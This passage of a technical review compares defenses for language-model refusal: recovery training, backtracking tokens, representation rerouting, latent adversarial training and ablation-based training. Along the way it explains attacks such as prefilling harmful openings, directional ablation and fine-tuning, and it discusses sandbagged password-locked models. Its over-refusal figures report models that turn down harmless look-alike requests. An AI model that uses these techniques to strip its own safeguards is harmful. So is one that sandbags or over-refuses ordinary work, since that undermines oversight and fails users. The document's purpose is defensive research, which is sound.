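| Answer begun with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimized text added to the request (HEx-PHI requests) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Same, with AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Worst answer over many sampling settings (HEx-PHI requests) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Same, with MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

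Apart from the last row, the relative improvement was largest in the tests closest to the training examples. The original model didn't receive the same extra training with $k$ fixed at zero, so more practice at refusing could explain part of the improvement in the last four rows.

The model's usefulness hardly changed on AlpacaEval, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model's answers to ordinary requests fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, AlpacaEval isn't designed to detect over-refusal.

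Recovery training also protected the model somewhat against later fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the recovery-trained model gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the original model. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the rates were 55.2% and 88.9%. Recovery training reduced harmful answers by a much larger proportion when the loss of safety was accidental than when it was deliberate.

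Qi and colleagues tested harmful openings of at most 40 tokens, well within the range the model had seen in training. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested much longer ones. After 500 harmful tokens, a recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the original model refused at most 1.3% of the time. The protection therefore extended beyond the usual training lengths, but it weakened as the openings grew longer. The paper concludes that the method only moves the point of failure deeper into the answer.

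### Variants with unlearning, resets and partial deletion

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) combines recovery examples with a second objective that makes harmful answers less likely. The researchers argue that DPO is poorly suited to teaching refusal because its training signal fades once the refusal has gained enough probability relative to the harmful answer, even if the refusal is still unlikely. Their loss keeps raising the refusal's probability. One version also gives extra weight to the words that matter most for switching from a harmful answer to a refusal, such as "However" or "Sorry". It estimates a word's importance by comparing the word's probability under a model already tuned for safety with its probability under the reference model.

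A model that turns back to a refusal still leaves the harmful opening on the screen. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, instead trained models to produce a special reset token, after which software deletes everything before the token and shows the user only what follows. The SFT examples resemble those of Qi and colleagues, with the reset token placed before the safe answer. A safety classifier selects openings that are already recognizably unsafe. DPO then teaches the model when to reset, using two kinds of pairs:

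- An unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer is preferred to the complete unsafe answer.
- A safe answer is preferred to a safe opening followed by a reset and an unsafe answer.

Zhang and colleagues started from base models and trained comparison models on the same data without resets, which makes the effect of resetting easier to isolate. Llama 3 8B reset on only 0.2% of the safety test requests after SFT alone, but on 49.9% after DPO. The full training reduced unsafe answers from 5.2% to 1.5% in Llama and from 10.8% to 6.1% in Gemma 2 2B. When the testers supplied a compliant opening, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 85.0% to 2.6% in Llama and from 50.4% to 11.6% in Gemma. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality on a ten-point scale, rose from 6.68 to 7.12 for Llama and fell from 5.20 to 4.96 for Gemma.

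The high reset rate means the models often discarded safe text. On the safety requests, the resets delayed the first visible word by about a second and reduced output per second by about 12%. The models almost never reset on other kinds of requests.

Deleting a whole answer is wasteful if only one sentence is harmful. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained models to name the kind of violation and state how many tokens to remove. They created the first training examples by inserting harmful passages into good answers, so the correct continuation was already known. The models then practiced on their own answers through reinforcement learning. A judge model gave 1 point for a safe answer or a successful correction, and −1 for a harmful answer left uncorrected. There was a half-point penalty for deleting harmless text.

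On one set of harmful requests, this training reduced the attack success rate from 24–28% to 1–2% across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. When testers introduced harmful material after a harmless beginning, the rate fell from 68–81% to 3–7%. Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by no more than about half a point. Sel and colleagues also report results on other attacks, but the figures for their untreated model exactly match Qi and colleagues' Llama-2 figures, so those comparisons may mix different models.

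These variants extend safety deep into the answer but can make it depend on a few special tokens. When Sel and colleagues prevented their model from producing the backtracking tokens, the success rate of attacks rose from 1% to 18%, close to the 24% for the untreated model. The harmful text also remains in the raw output until software removes it. The method therefore suits models that run behind a company's own software better than models whose weights are public.

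### Costs in a later comparison

Coalson and Hong used recovery training, which they label RT, as a baseline for their own method. They measured the average success rate of six attacks and the share of 50 harmless requests from XSTest that each model answered. XSTest requests resemble harmful ones but are safe. The table shows each result before and after recovery training:

| Model | Attack success | XSTest requests answered | General accuracy | MT-Bench |
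|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 14.2% → 2.2% | 72% → 30% | 58.5% → 57.0% | 6.0 → 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 2.2% | 98% → 26% | 61.2% → 59.1% | 6.4 → 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 2.6% | 98% → 40% | 61.2% → 45.5% | 6.8 → 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 39.6% | 100% → 100% | 67.5% → 51.4% | 6.8 → 6.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% → 9.0% | 94% → 98% | 68.4% → 64.2% | 7.0 → 4.8 |

After this training, Llama 3 answered 13 of the 50 harmless requests that look harmful, down from 49. It still answered 96.8% of ordinary Alpaca requests, so a test without the look-alikes would have missed nearly all of the over-refusal. Gemma 2 9B refused none of the look-alikes, but the attacks worked almost as well on it as before. Qwen resisted most attacks without refusing more harmless requests, but the quality of its conversations declined and one attack still succeeded 43% of the time.

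### Whether the recipe or the principle is to blame

Such different results from one method suggest that much of the loss of usefulness comes from the training data and settings. The harmless data are a likely cause. Qi and colleagues use Alpaca, a set of general instructions that gives a model little practice at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. The model may learn to refuse whenever it sees words common in harmful requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives "inject", "drop" and "execute" as examples, all of which are also ordinary words in database programming. In one of its experiments on a Llama 3 model, safety training with Alpaca as the harmless data raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 10% to 67%. Using harmless examples that contained the same trigger words gave a better balance between safety and usefulness.

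Coalson and Hong included 200 XSTest requests in the training data for their own method, separate from the 50 they used for testing. Their Llama 3 model answered 92% of the test requests. Some of its advantage over the recovery-trained model may come from those 200 examples.

Training on refusals written by another model may also do damage. In one of Coalson and Hong's examples, the recovery-trained Gemma 2 2B says a request is "not within my programming or ethical guidelines", a phrase much like Llama-2's usual refusal and unlike the original Gemma's. The model may have been learning another model's style along with the refusals. When Coalson and Hong trained Gemma 2 2B with their own method, using the model's own answers instead of prewritten ones lowered the attack success rate by 46.8% and raised compliance with harmless requests by 5.6%. A 5.6% difference in compliance couldn't by itself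 explain a fall from 98% to 40% on XSTest.

Data quality had a larger effect on general usefulness in Sel and colleagues' work. A model trained on examples from an earlier backtracking method won 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. A model trained on their improved examples, which were built from the model's own good answers, won 49.4%. Zhang and colleagues found that training data that was half safety data made models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer, so they used about 10%.

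Still, other researchers' mistakes in applying the method may not fully explain the over-refusal. Coalson and Hong used officially released models where they could, so their Llama-2 results may be for the model that Qi and colleagues trained. If so, the original model already over-refused, and AlpacaEval didn't detect it. Qi and colleagues call their implementation suboptimal because, without Meta's training data, they had to add recovery examples to a finished model instead of including them in its safety training from the start.

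It's also unclear how much of the increase in refusals of harmless requests comes from the harmful openings. Coalson and Hong compared each recovery-trained model with the original, which had received no extra refusal training. A fairer test would train two copies on the same requests and refusals, one with harmful openings and one without, then repeat both runs with harmless requests that look harmful added to the data. If only the copy with harmful openings still refused too many harmless requests, the cause would be recovery training itself. The results so far suggest that the細節 of how the models were trained are the more likely cause. The recovery-trained Gemma in *Any-Depth Alignment* refused 12.8% of XSTest requests, slightly fewer than the original's 14.0%, so a model can learn to recover from long harmful openings without refusing more harmless requests that look harmful.

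### Whether deeper refusals are also more spread out

Recovery training increases token depth by design. It could also spread refusal over more directions, because the model has to start refusing in many contexts. But the refusals still begin with the same few phrases. If Labunets is right that uniform openings create the single refusal direction, recovery examples don't remove that cause.

Coalson and Hong tested this by removing one refusal direction from each model. They used both the difference-in-means direction and one found by optimization. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models then answered:

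| Model | Difference-in-means direction removed, original → RT | Optimized direction removed, original → RT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 66.5% → 1.0% | 63.5% → 6.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0% → 2.0% | 93.0% → 16.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0% → 1.5% | 93.0% → 4.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% → 42.5% | 44.0% → 22.5% |

Three of the four models no longer depended on a single direction, a much larger change than Labunets obtained by varying the refusal openings. But these three models also refused most of the XSTest requests. Their refusals may have survived because the training created backup mechanisms, or because the models had become so inclined to refuse that losing one direction made little difference. Testing Qwen, which resisted most attacks without refusing more look-alikes, would help separate these explanations, but Coalson and Hong didn't include it.

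After recovery training, Gemma 2 9B's refusals still depended heavily on one direction. One of the six attacks succeeded 82.0% of the time, the same rate as against the original model, and reduced the activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%. When Coalson and Hong restored that activation, the success rate fell to zero. When they added a random vector of the same size instead, the rate was 80.0%. This may be the same recovery-trained Gemma that refused about half the time after 500 harmful tokens in *Any-Depth Alignment*, since both studies used existing checkpoints. If so, the model gained considerable token depth while its refusals still depended mainly on a single direction.

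Coalson and Hong removed only one direction at a time from the recovery-trained models, so two or three directions together might still control refusal. There is even less evidence about weights, because Coalson and Hong disabled safety-related neurons in the original models and in those trained with their own method, but not in the recovery-trained ones. The speed at which safety fades in Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments doesn't show where it was stored either.

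## Representation rerouting: making harmful internal states unusable

Recovery training teaches a model to refuse at more points in its answer, but safety still depends on refusal. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) introduces representation rerouting, which is meant to work even when the model fails to refuse. The method changes the activations that a model needs to write a harmful answer. If someone gets a rerouted model to start a burglary guide, its activations soon diverge from those needed to write the next step, and the text usually turns into nonsense.

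### Two sets of training texts

The method needs a set of harmful texts, on which the model's activations should change, and a retain set, on which they should stay the same. Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They discarded texts that closely resembled the requests they later used for testing. The retain set contained ordinary conversations and requests from XSTest.

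Llama 3 8B needed two adjustments because it already refused well. A harmful request tends to put such a model into a state that leads to a refusal, but the researchers wanted to reroute the states that produce harmful answers. They therefore included harmful answers without the requests, which lowered the average attack success rate on six tests from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's ability to refuse normally. Leaving those refusals out lowered the rate to 0.6% but made the model less capable.

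### The loss

The researchers start with two identical copies of the model and freeze one as a reference. At each step, both copies read a harmful text $x_s$ and a retained text $x_r$, and the training program compares their activations at layers 10 and 20:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\Big(\cos\big(a_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, a_{\text{new}}(x_s)\big)\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \big\lVert a_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - a_{\text{new}}(x_r)\big\rVert_2$$

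Here $a_{\text{orig}}$ is the frozen copy's activation and $a_{\text{new}}$ the trained copy's. The rerouting loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ uses their cosine similarity. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

| Cosine similarity | Rerouting loss | Effect on the new activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Training pushes it further from the original |
| 0 | 0 | None |
| −0.3 | 0 | None |

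The cosine starts at 1 and falls to 0, where the two activations are at right angles. Training then doesn't push the new activation further toward the opposite direction, where it would still carry the original information with the sign reversed.

The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the distance between the frozen and trained copies' activations. If these are $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$, their cosine is 1 but the retain loss is 5, so this loss also penalizes changes in length.

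The total loss is $c_s\mathcal{L}_s + c_r\mathcal{L}_r$, and the two weights change over the $T$ training steps:

$$c_s = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

For Llama 3, $\alpha$ was 10, so the rerouting weight fell from 10 to 7.5 halfway through training and 5 at the end, while the retain weight rose from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Early training mostly disrupts the harmful states, and later training gives more weight to keeping everything else intact.

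Zou and colleagues keep the model's own weights fixed and train low-rank adapters (LoRA) on the matrices in layers 0 to 20. Each adapter is a product of two thin matrices, $BA$, added to an existing matrix $W$. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the rank used for rerouting as 16. At that rank, the adapter for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Training took 150 steps, about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

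### Results

Zou and colleagues tested the models in ten ways, none of which they had used as training examples. The table shows results before and after rerouting:

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 12.4% → 1.2% | 57.8% → 4.9% |
| Answer begun with a compliant opening | 84.9% → 3.3% | 95.0% → 4.9% |
| Computer-optimized text added to the request | 44.5% → 2.5% | 88.7% → 11.2% |
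| Activations shifted toward compliance | 91.2% → 8.7% | 73.7% → 6.2% |
| Average attack success, all ten tests | 38.1% → 3.8% | 76.7% → 9.8% |
| MT-Bench | 8.05 → 8.00 | 7.60 → 7.53 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 68.8% → 68.3% | 65.4% → 65.4% |

The improvement after a compliant opening is the result most relevant to token depth. One of the ten results, the claimed robustness to unconstrained embedding-level attacks, didn't hold up. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) reports that a stronger attack succeeded every time on the two rerouted models and on ordinary chat models.

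Rerouting seems to reduce capability only slightly. Zou and colleagues measured Llama 3's score in school mathematics at 78.6% before rerouting and 78.5% after. Xie and colleagues report a drop from 75.4% to 42.8%, but this is probably a copying error, because their knowledge and mathematics figures for the rerouted Llama 3 are identical to those for their rerouted Mistral.

### Effects on harmless requests

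A rerouted model can fail a harmless request by refusing it or by answering with nonsense. Zou and colleagues therefore checked for both refusal phrases and improbable text when they tested the models on 500 harmless requests from real conversations. Rerouting raised the failure rate from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

Few of those requests were likely to resemble harmful ones. XSTest would be a harder test, but the released models were trained on its requests as part of the retain set. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compares these models with versions trained without XSTest. Without that training, Llama answered slightly fewer XSTest requests, while Mistral answered far fewer because it had learned to produce gibberish as a defense.

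Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, found a larger increase when they extended rerouting to attacks spread over several messages. With harmful conversations added to the training data, Llama 3 refused 23.6% of XSTest requests, up from 6.8%, and 36.0% of requests from OR-Bench, a similar test, up from 8.0%. Its general knowledge score hardly changed. Their experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B show how much depended on the training data:

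| Version of Qwen 2.5 7B | Success of one multi-message attack | XSTest refused | OR-Bench refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0% | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Rerouted on single requests | 63.0% | 9.2% | 6.7% |
| Harmful conversations added | 15.5% | 20.4% | 34.0% |
| Harmless look-alikes also added to the retain set | 15.5% | 18.0% | 6.3% |
| Extra separation loss also added | 17.5% | 10.4% | 5.3% |

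Lu and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to overlapping activations. In their plots, some harmless requests about sensitive subjects lie among the harmful ones, so rerouting disrupts both. Their separation loss pushes the activations for refusals toward right angles with those for safe answers to these borderline requests. Most of the over-refusal disappeared while the protection remained, so over-refusal doesn't appear to be an unavoidable result of rerouting. However, the borderline requests in the retain set came from the same source as OR-Bench, which probably explains why they helped much less on XSTest.

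### What rerouting does to localization

To see where rerouting takes effect, Zou and colleagues gave the original and rerouted versions of Llama 3 the same opening of a harmful answer and compared their activations token by token. At layer 5 the activations stayed similar. From layer 10 onward, their cosine similarity dropped sharply while the models were still processing the opening. Their norms also often grew much larger, although the loss doesn't reward this on harmful texts. When the researchers disguised a key word in the opening, rerouting changed Mistral's activations mainly after the model had started generating text.

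In these examples, rerouting responds to harmful content as it appears, anywhere in the answer, so it is deep in terms of token depth. The change starts at layer 10, but this is little evidence of where the model naturally represents harm, because the researchers chose layers 10 and 20 for the loss.

Harmful requests also don't seem to share a single internal state. Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm. Each was well protected in its own category, and its protection elsewhere depended largely on how closely the categories were related. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over better than training on cybercrime alone. Lu and colleagues suggest that models that reason before answering may also represent harm differently. They found that rerouting barely helped two such models, lowering the rate of harmful answers from 55.4% to 52.8%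 in one and from 60.4% to 57.9% in the other.

If rerouting acts on harmful states and leaves the decision to refuse alone, removing the refusal direction shouldn't restore harmful answers. Xie and colleagues tested this with the direction computed from each trained model, and also with the one from the model before the extra training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models then answered:

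| Model | Original | Recovery-trained | Rerouted | Rerouted, original model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 77.7% | 1.2% | 48.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 90.4% | 80.6% | 66.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 77.4% | 39.5% | 27.8% |

Rerouting made all three models less dependent on a single direction, but none became fully independent of it. The 1.2% for Llama 3 understates its remaining dependence, which shows more clearly when the older direction is removed instead. Rerouting distorts the activations for harmful text, so a direction computed from them may be a poor estimate of the one that triggers refusals. It's less clear why any harmful answers return. Perhaps the adapters detect harm partly through the same signal that triggers refusals, so removing it disables both rerouting and refusal.

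The recovery-trained models in this comparison depended on a single direction almost as much as the original models did, and the Llama 3 version refused only 20.0% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. This fits the suspicion that Coalson and Hong's recovery-trained Llama models withstood ablation largely because they refused so readily.

A test on hidden abilities gives stronger evidence that rerouting is hard to undo with a fixed edit. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested models trained to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. They computed the average difference between activations with and without the password. Setting the locked model's activations along that direction to their unlocked value recovered 99% of the lost accuracy. When they added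 rerouting to the locked model before making the same edit, the edit slightly lowered accuracy (a recovery of −11%). More flexible edits recovered at most 2%, even though one reproduced the unlocked activations almost exactly along that direction.

The researchers' explanation is that the rerouting layers act again each time the model processes text, so they disrupt whatever an earlier edit has repaired. The rerouted model still had the ability, since it scored within four percentage points of its ceiling when given the password. Removing the rerouting adapter restored the ordinary lock.

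Their result was weaker on a rerouted model that another group released. The edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers scored only the choice of answer, but only 35% when the model also had to write coherent text. Rerouting may therefore damage the model's ability to write an answer more than the information behind it, and a test that scores a single token can miss the protection.

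The change is easy to find in the weights because it is all in the adapters. But the adapters rely on the rest of the model to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. Zou and colleagues showed that the original model already had this information by training a small classifier on its activations and stopping the answer whenever the classifier detected harm. Across five tests, Llama 3 gave harmful answers an average of 6.8% of the time with the classifier and 3.1% with rerouting, compared with 32.6% for the original model, at the same rate of failures on harmless requests. The tests didn't target the classifier directly, so they may overstate how well it works.

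### Further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change the weights that do the rerouting, but a fixed edit to the activations can't. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several versions of Llama 3 8B in five ways. The rerouted model was much safer than the ordinary chat model before fine-tuning, but afterward the average attack success rate was 84.8% for the rerouted model and 72.5% for the chat model.

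Other researchers have used rerouting to suppress knowledge instead of harmful answers in general. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B. They scored each method by how much of the knowledge it removed, minus the loss in general ability:

$$S = \frac{(\text{fall in hazardous knowledge}) - (\text{fall in general ability})}{\text{original hazardous knowledge} - \text{chance}}$$

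Rerouting lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing, and general ability by about one point. Its score was therefore $(0.44 - 0.01)/(0.70 - 0.25) \approx 0.96$, the best of the eight. Attacks through the prompt raised accuracy only to 28%, but the most effective change to the model's activations or weights raised it to 66%. For every method that kept the model useful, including rerouting, 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning restored more than 30 percentage points of accuracy.

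Fine-tuning can undo rerouting even when the training data isn't about the suppressed subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that rerouting quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. Those articles would have taught the models little of the specialized biology in the test, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Before fine-tuning, rerouted models mostly failed to answer questions on the subject even when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Models that had never learned the subject could use the passage, so removing the knowledge can't produce this effect. This supports the idea that rerouting disrupts how a model processes a subject and leaves the stored facts in place. No model withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

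After Le and colleagues added rerouting to their password-locked models, even fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the lost accuracy. In the other three studies, fine-tuning reversed most of the effect, as one would expect if a small change to the weights blocks abilities the model still has. The tasks and fine-tuning settings differed, so it isn't clear why the protection lasted longer in Le and colleagues' models.

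## Adversarial training on the model's internal activations

Rerouting disrupts the activations behind harmful answers. A related group of methods disrupts the activations behind refusals, but only during training, and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Training has to build a second refusal mechanism if the disruption disables the existing one, but may only strengthen the existing one if the disruption is mild.

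### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) alternates between an attack and a repair. ("Latent" refers to the model's internal activations.) For each training text, a search program looks for a small vector $\delta$ that makes the model perform as badly as possible when added to its activations $a$. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model performs well despite $\delta$. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, pursue the goal

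$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x;\ a+\delta)\big]$$

where $y$ is the desired answer and $\epsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they disturbed only layer 4 of 32. They found LAT sensitive to the choice of layer, and some runs strengthened unwanted behaviors that they had planted in the model beforehand.

This form of LAT is untargeted, because the attack only makes the desired answer less likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used a targeted form, in which the attack also makes a particular harmful answer more likely. The attack disturbed the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, but only at the tokens of the request. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues combined this with ordinary refusal training and with embedding-level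 adversarial training, which disturbs the token embeddings before the first layer.

On Llama 3 8B, the full combination reduced the rate of harmful answers after a compliant opening from 48.8% to 6.8%, while refusal training alone reduced it to 13.5%. The MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and training took nine times as much computation as refusal training. Sheshadri and colleagues hoped LAT would remove the mechanisms that produce harmful answers, but they left it to others to examine the internals of the trained models.

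LAT could also work without spreading refusal out. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along one direction exceeds 2.5, and a harmful request produces a value of 3. If $\epsilon$ is 1, the attack can lower the value to 2 and prevent the refusal. If training raises the original value to 5, the attack can lower it only to 4, and the model refuses. Refusal still depends on that one direction, so directional ablation, which sets the value to 0, would still prevent it.

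Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. They compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with two further-trained versions, one using untargeted LAT at layer 4 and one using embedding-level training. They subtracted the activations for 100 harmless requests from those for 100 harmful ones, pair by pair, and measured how much of the variance two components explained. Then they removed refusal directions and counted the remaining refusals on 520 harmful requests:

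| Version of Llama-2 7B | Variance in two components | Refusals left, own direction removed | Refusals left, original model's direction removed | Refusals left, LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tuning | 54% | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-level training | 49% | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 74% | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

LAT concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in fewer dimensions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected the opposite. The first component explained 54% of the variance after LAT, 49% after standard tuning and 44% after embedding-level training, which corresponds to stable ranks of about 1.9, 2.0 and 2.3. Refusals were easier to remove in models with a lower stable rank, as Labunets would predict, but three models with such similar values are weak evidence.

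The LAT model refused less often than the original when each model's own refusal direction was removed, but the difference is small enough to be chance. When the same direction was removed from both, the LAT model refused more often, whichever direction was used. LAT therefore seems to have made refusal slightly harder to remove, while also making the refusal direction easier to estimate accurately. A direction computed from the LAT model is better at disabling refusal in all three versions.

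### Removing the refusal direction during training

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that four kinds of prompt attack all weakened the activation along the refusal direction, and that restoring it made most of those attacks fail. Their training method, ReFAT, uses ablation of this direction as the disturbance, because a model can't compensate for complete removal of the refusal signal by making it stronger. A model that can refuse without this direction should then resist many attacks that it never saw in training.

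ReFAT minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x;\,a_{-r})\;-\;(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x;\,a)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{D_u}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x;\,a)$$

where $a_{-r}$ stands for the activations without the refusal direction. $D_r$ pairs harmful requests with refusals, and $D_u$ pairs harmless requests with helpful answers. Yu and colleagues set $p$ to 0.5, so the model practices refusing with the direction removed about half the time. If a refusal has a probability of 98% normally and 1% after ablation, the first term is 2.30 and the second 0.01, so nearly all the pressure to change comes from the ablated case.

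The direction moves as the weights change, so the training program recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. With batches of 32, this adds two forward passes (runs of the model on a batch) every four steps. ReFAT therefore averages 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass (which computes the gradients) per step. LAT needs 11 of each because it searches for a new disturbance at every step.

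Yu and colleagues argue that ablation comes close to the worst possible disturbance. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length, and refusal directions from the last few layers ranked among the most damaging. But this is a weak test, because almost all random vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions have little overlap with any direction that matters. A comparison with disturbances found by a search like LAT's would have been harder to pass.

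The results of the training are more convincing, because one of the comparison models saw the same data without any ablation. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully after ablation:

| Model | Original | Plain refusal training | Embedding-level training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 36.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 67.2% | 21.1% |
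| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 64.4% | 18.8% |

Llama 3's MMLU score fell from 65.9% to 65.2%, and it answered about as many XSTest requests as before. Without ablation, the ReFAT version gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time, so ablation raised that rate by less than three percentage points. In Gemma, plain refusal training alone achieved much of the improvement.

In the examples Yu and colleagues print, the ablated ReFAT model still opens in a friendly tone, as if about to help, and then declines. They also found that some attacks succeeded by getting the model to use Italian or slang, which differed from the ordinary English instructions used to compute the direction.

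Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce the published results.

### Why the results for LAT differ

Yu and colleagues also tested LAT, which lowered Llama 3's rate of harmful answers after ablation from 53.3% to 45.0%. Abbas and colleagues measured a slight loss, but they tested a different method under the same name, using the untargeted form at one early layer of Llama-2. Yu and colleagues used the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, which had also undergone refusal training and embedding-level training. Any of these differences could have produced the modest gain.

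The test matters too. Two other teams have measured LAT on Llama 3 8B, probably with the same released model:

| Test | Harmful answers after ablation, original model | Harmful answers after ablation, LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 53.3% | 45.0% |
| Coalson and Hong, difference-in-means direction | 92.0% | 51.5% |
| Coalson and Hong, optimized direction | 93.0% | 23.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | 92.5% | 91.0% |

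LAT gives substantial protection or almost none, depending on the test. Yu and colleagues set the activation along the refusal direction to its average on harmless requests rather than to zero, because zero is an unusual value in Llama 3. This keeps the model closer to its normal state, but it may be a weaker attack, as the low rate for the original model suggests. The teams also chose their directions differently, and a poor choice can make any model look robust.

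Yu et al. and Abbas et al. do agree that embedding-level training protected refusal from ablation better than LAT did. Coalson and Hong mostly found the same, but their embedding-trained Llama 3 answered only 18% of XSTest requests, so its refusals may have survived ablation because it refused almost anything suspicious.

### Removing a fixed direction at random

Xie and colleagues call their version DeepRefusal. They compute the refusal direction once, before training, and keep it fixed. They had tried recomputing it as ReFAT does, but the new directions were unstable and often didn't control refusal. During training, they remove the fixed direction $\hat r$ at random layers $l$ and token positions $t$:

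$$a_t^{(l)\prime} = a_t^{(l)} - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\;\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}a_t^{(l)})$$

$Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. $p$ is usually 0.5, so both are 1 a quarter of the time, and the model sometimes loses the refusal signal partway through its computation and has to rebuild it. The training data also include recovery examples with harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens.

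In the main test, DeepRefusal's Llama 3 8B answered 0.2% of harmful requests after ablation, compared with 92.5% for the original model. A version with recomputed directions answered 75.8%. This result casts some doubt on ReFAT, but that version isn't a replication of ReFAT because it kept DeepRefusal's random layers and tokens. It also continued harmful openings 76.2% of the time, even though Xie and colleagues describe only the direction as different, so something more general may have gone wrong in the run.

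A series of runs with different values of $p$ gives a better view of what training does to refusal. The middle columns show harmful answers after ablation, and the last shows over-refusal on requests from XSTest and OR-Bench:

| $p$ | New model's direction removed | Original model's direction removed | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 76.6% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 56.6% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 11.1% | 23.5% |
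| 0.5 | 3.3% | 0.4% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 49.5% |

At $p = 0.3$, refusal hardly depended on the original direction anymore, but removing the model's new direction still stopped most refusals. Training had apparently moved refusal to another direction without creating a working backup. Similarly, in Llama-2 7B at $p = 0.5$, removing the original direction produced no harmful answers, but removing the new one produced them 36.9% of the time. Testing only the original direction would therefore have made both models look much safer than they were.

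More frequent ablation solved this problem in Llama 3, but the model became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. At a frequency of 0.5, Xie and colleagues measured little change in knowledge, but the school mathematics score fell from 75.4% to 72.4% and the MT-Bench score fell from 6.9 to 5.9. Ordinary refusal training on the same data also lowered the mathematics and MT-Bench scores, so ablation isn't responsible for all of the loss.

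### Removing every direction found so far

If training against one direction can move refusal to a second, the obvious response is to remove both and train again. Coalson and Hong do this repeatedly. They call the goal fail-closed alignment, by analogy with a door that stays locked when part of the lock breaks. Each round has four steps:

1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using Wollschläger and colleagues' optimization method.
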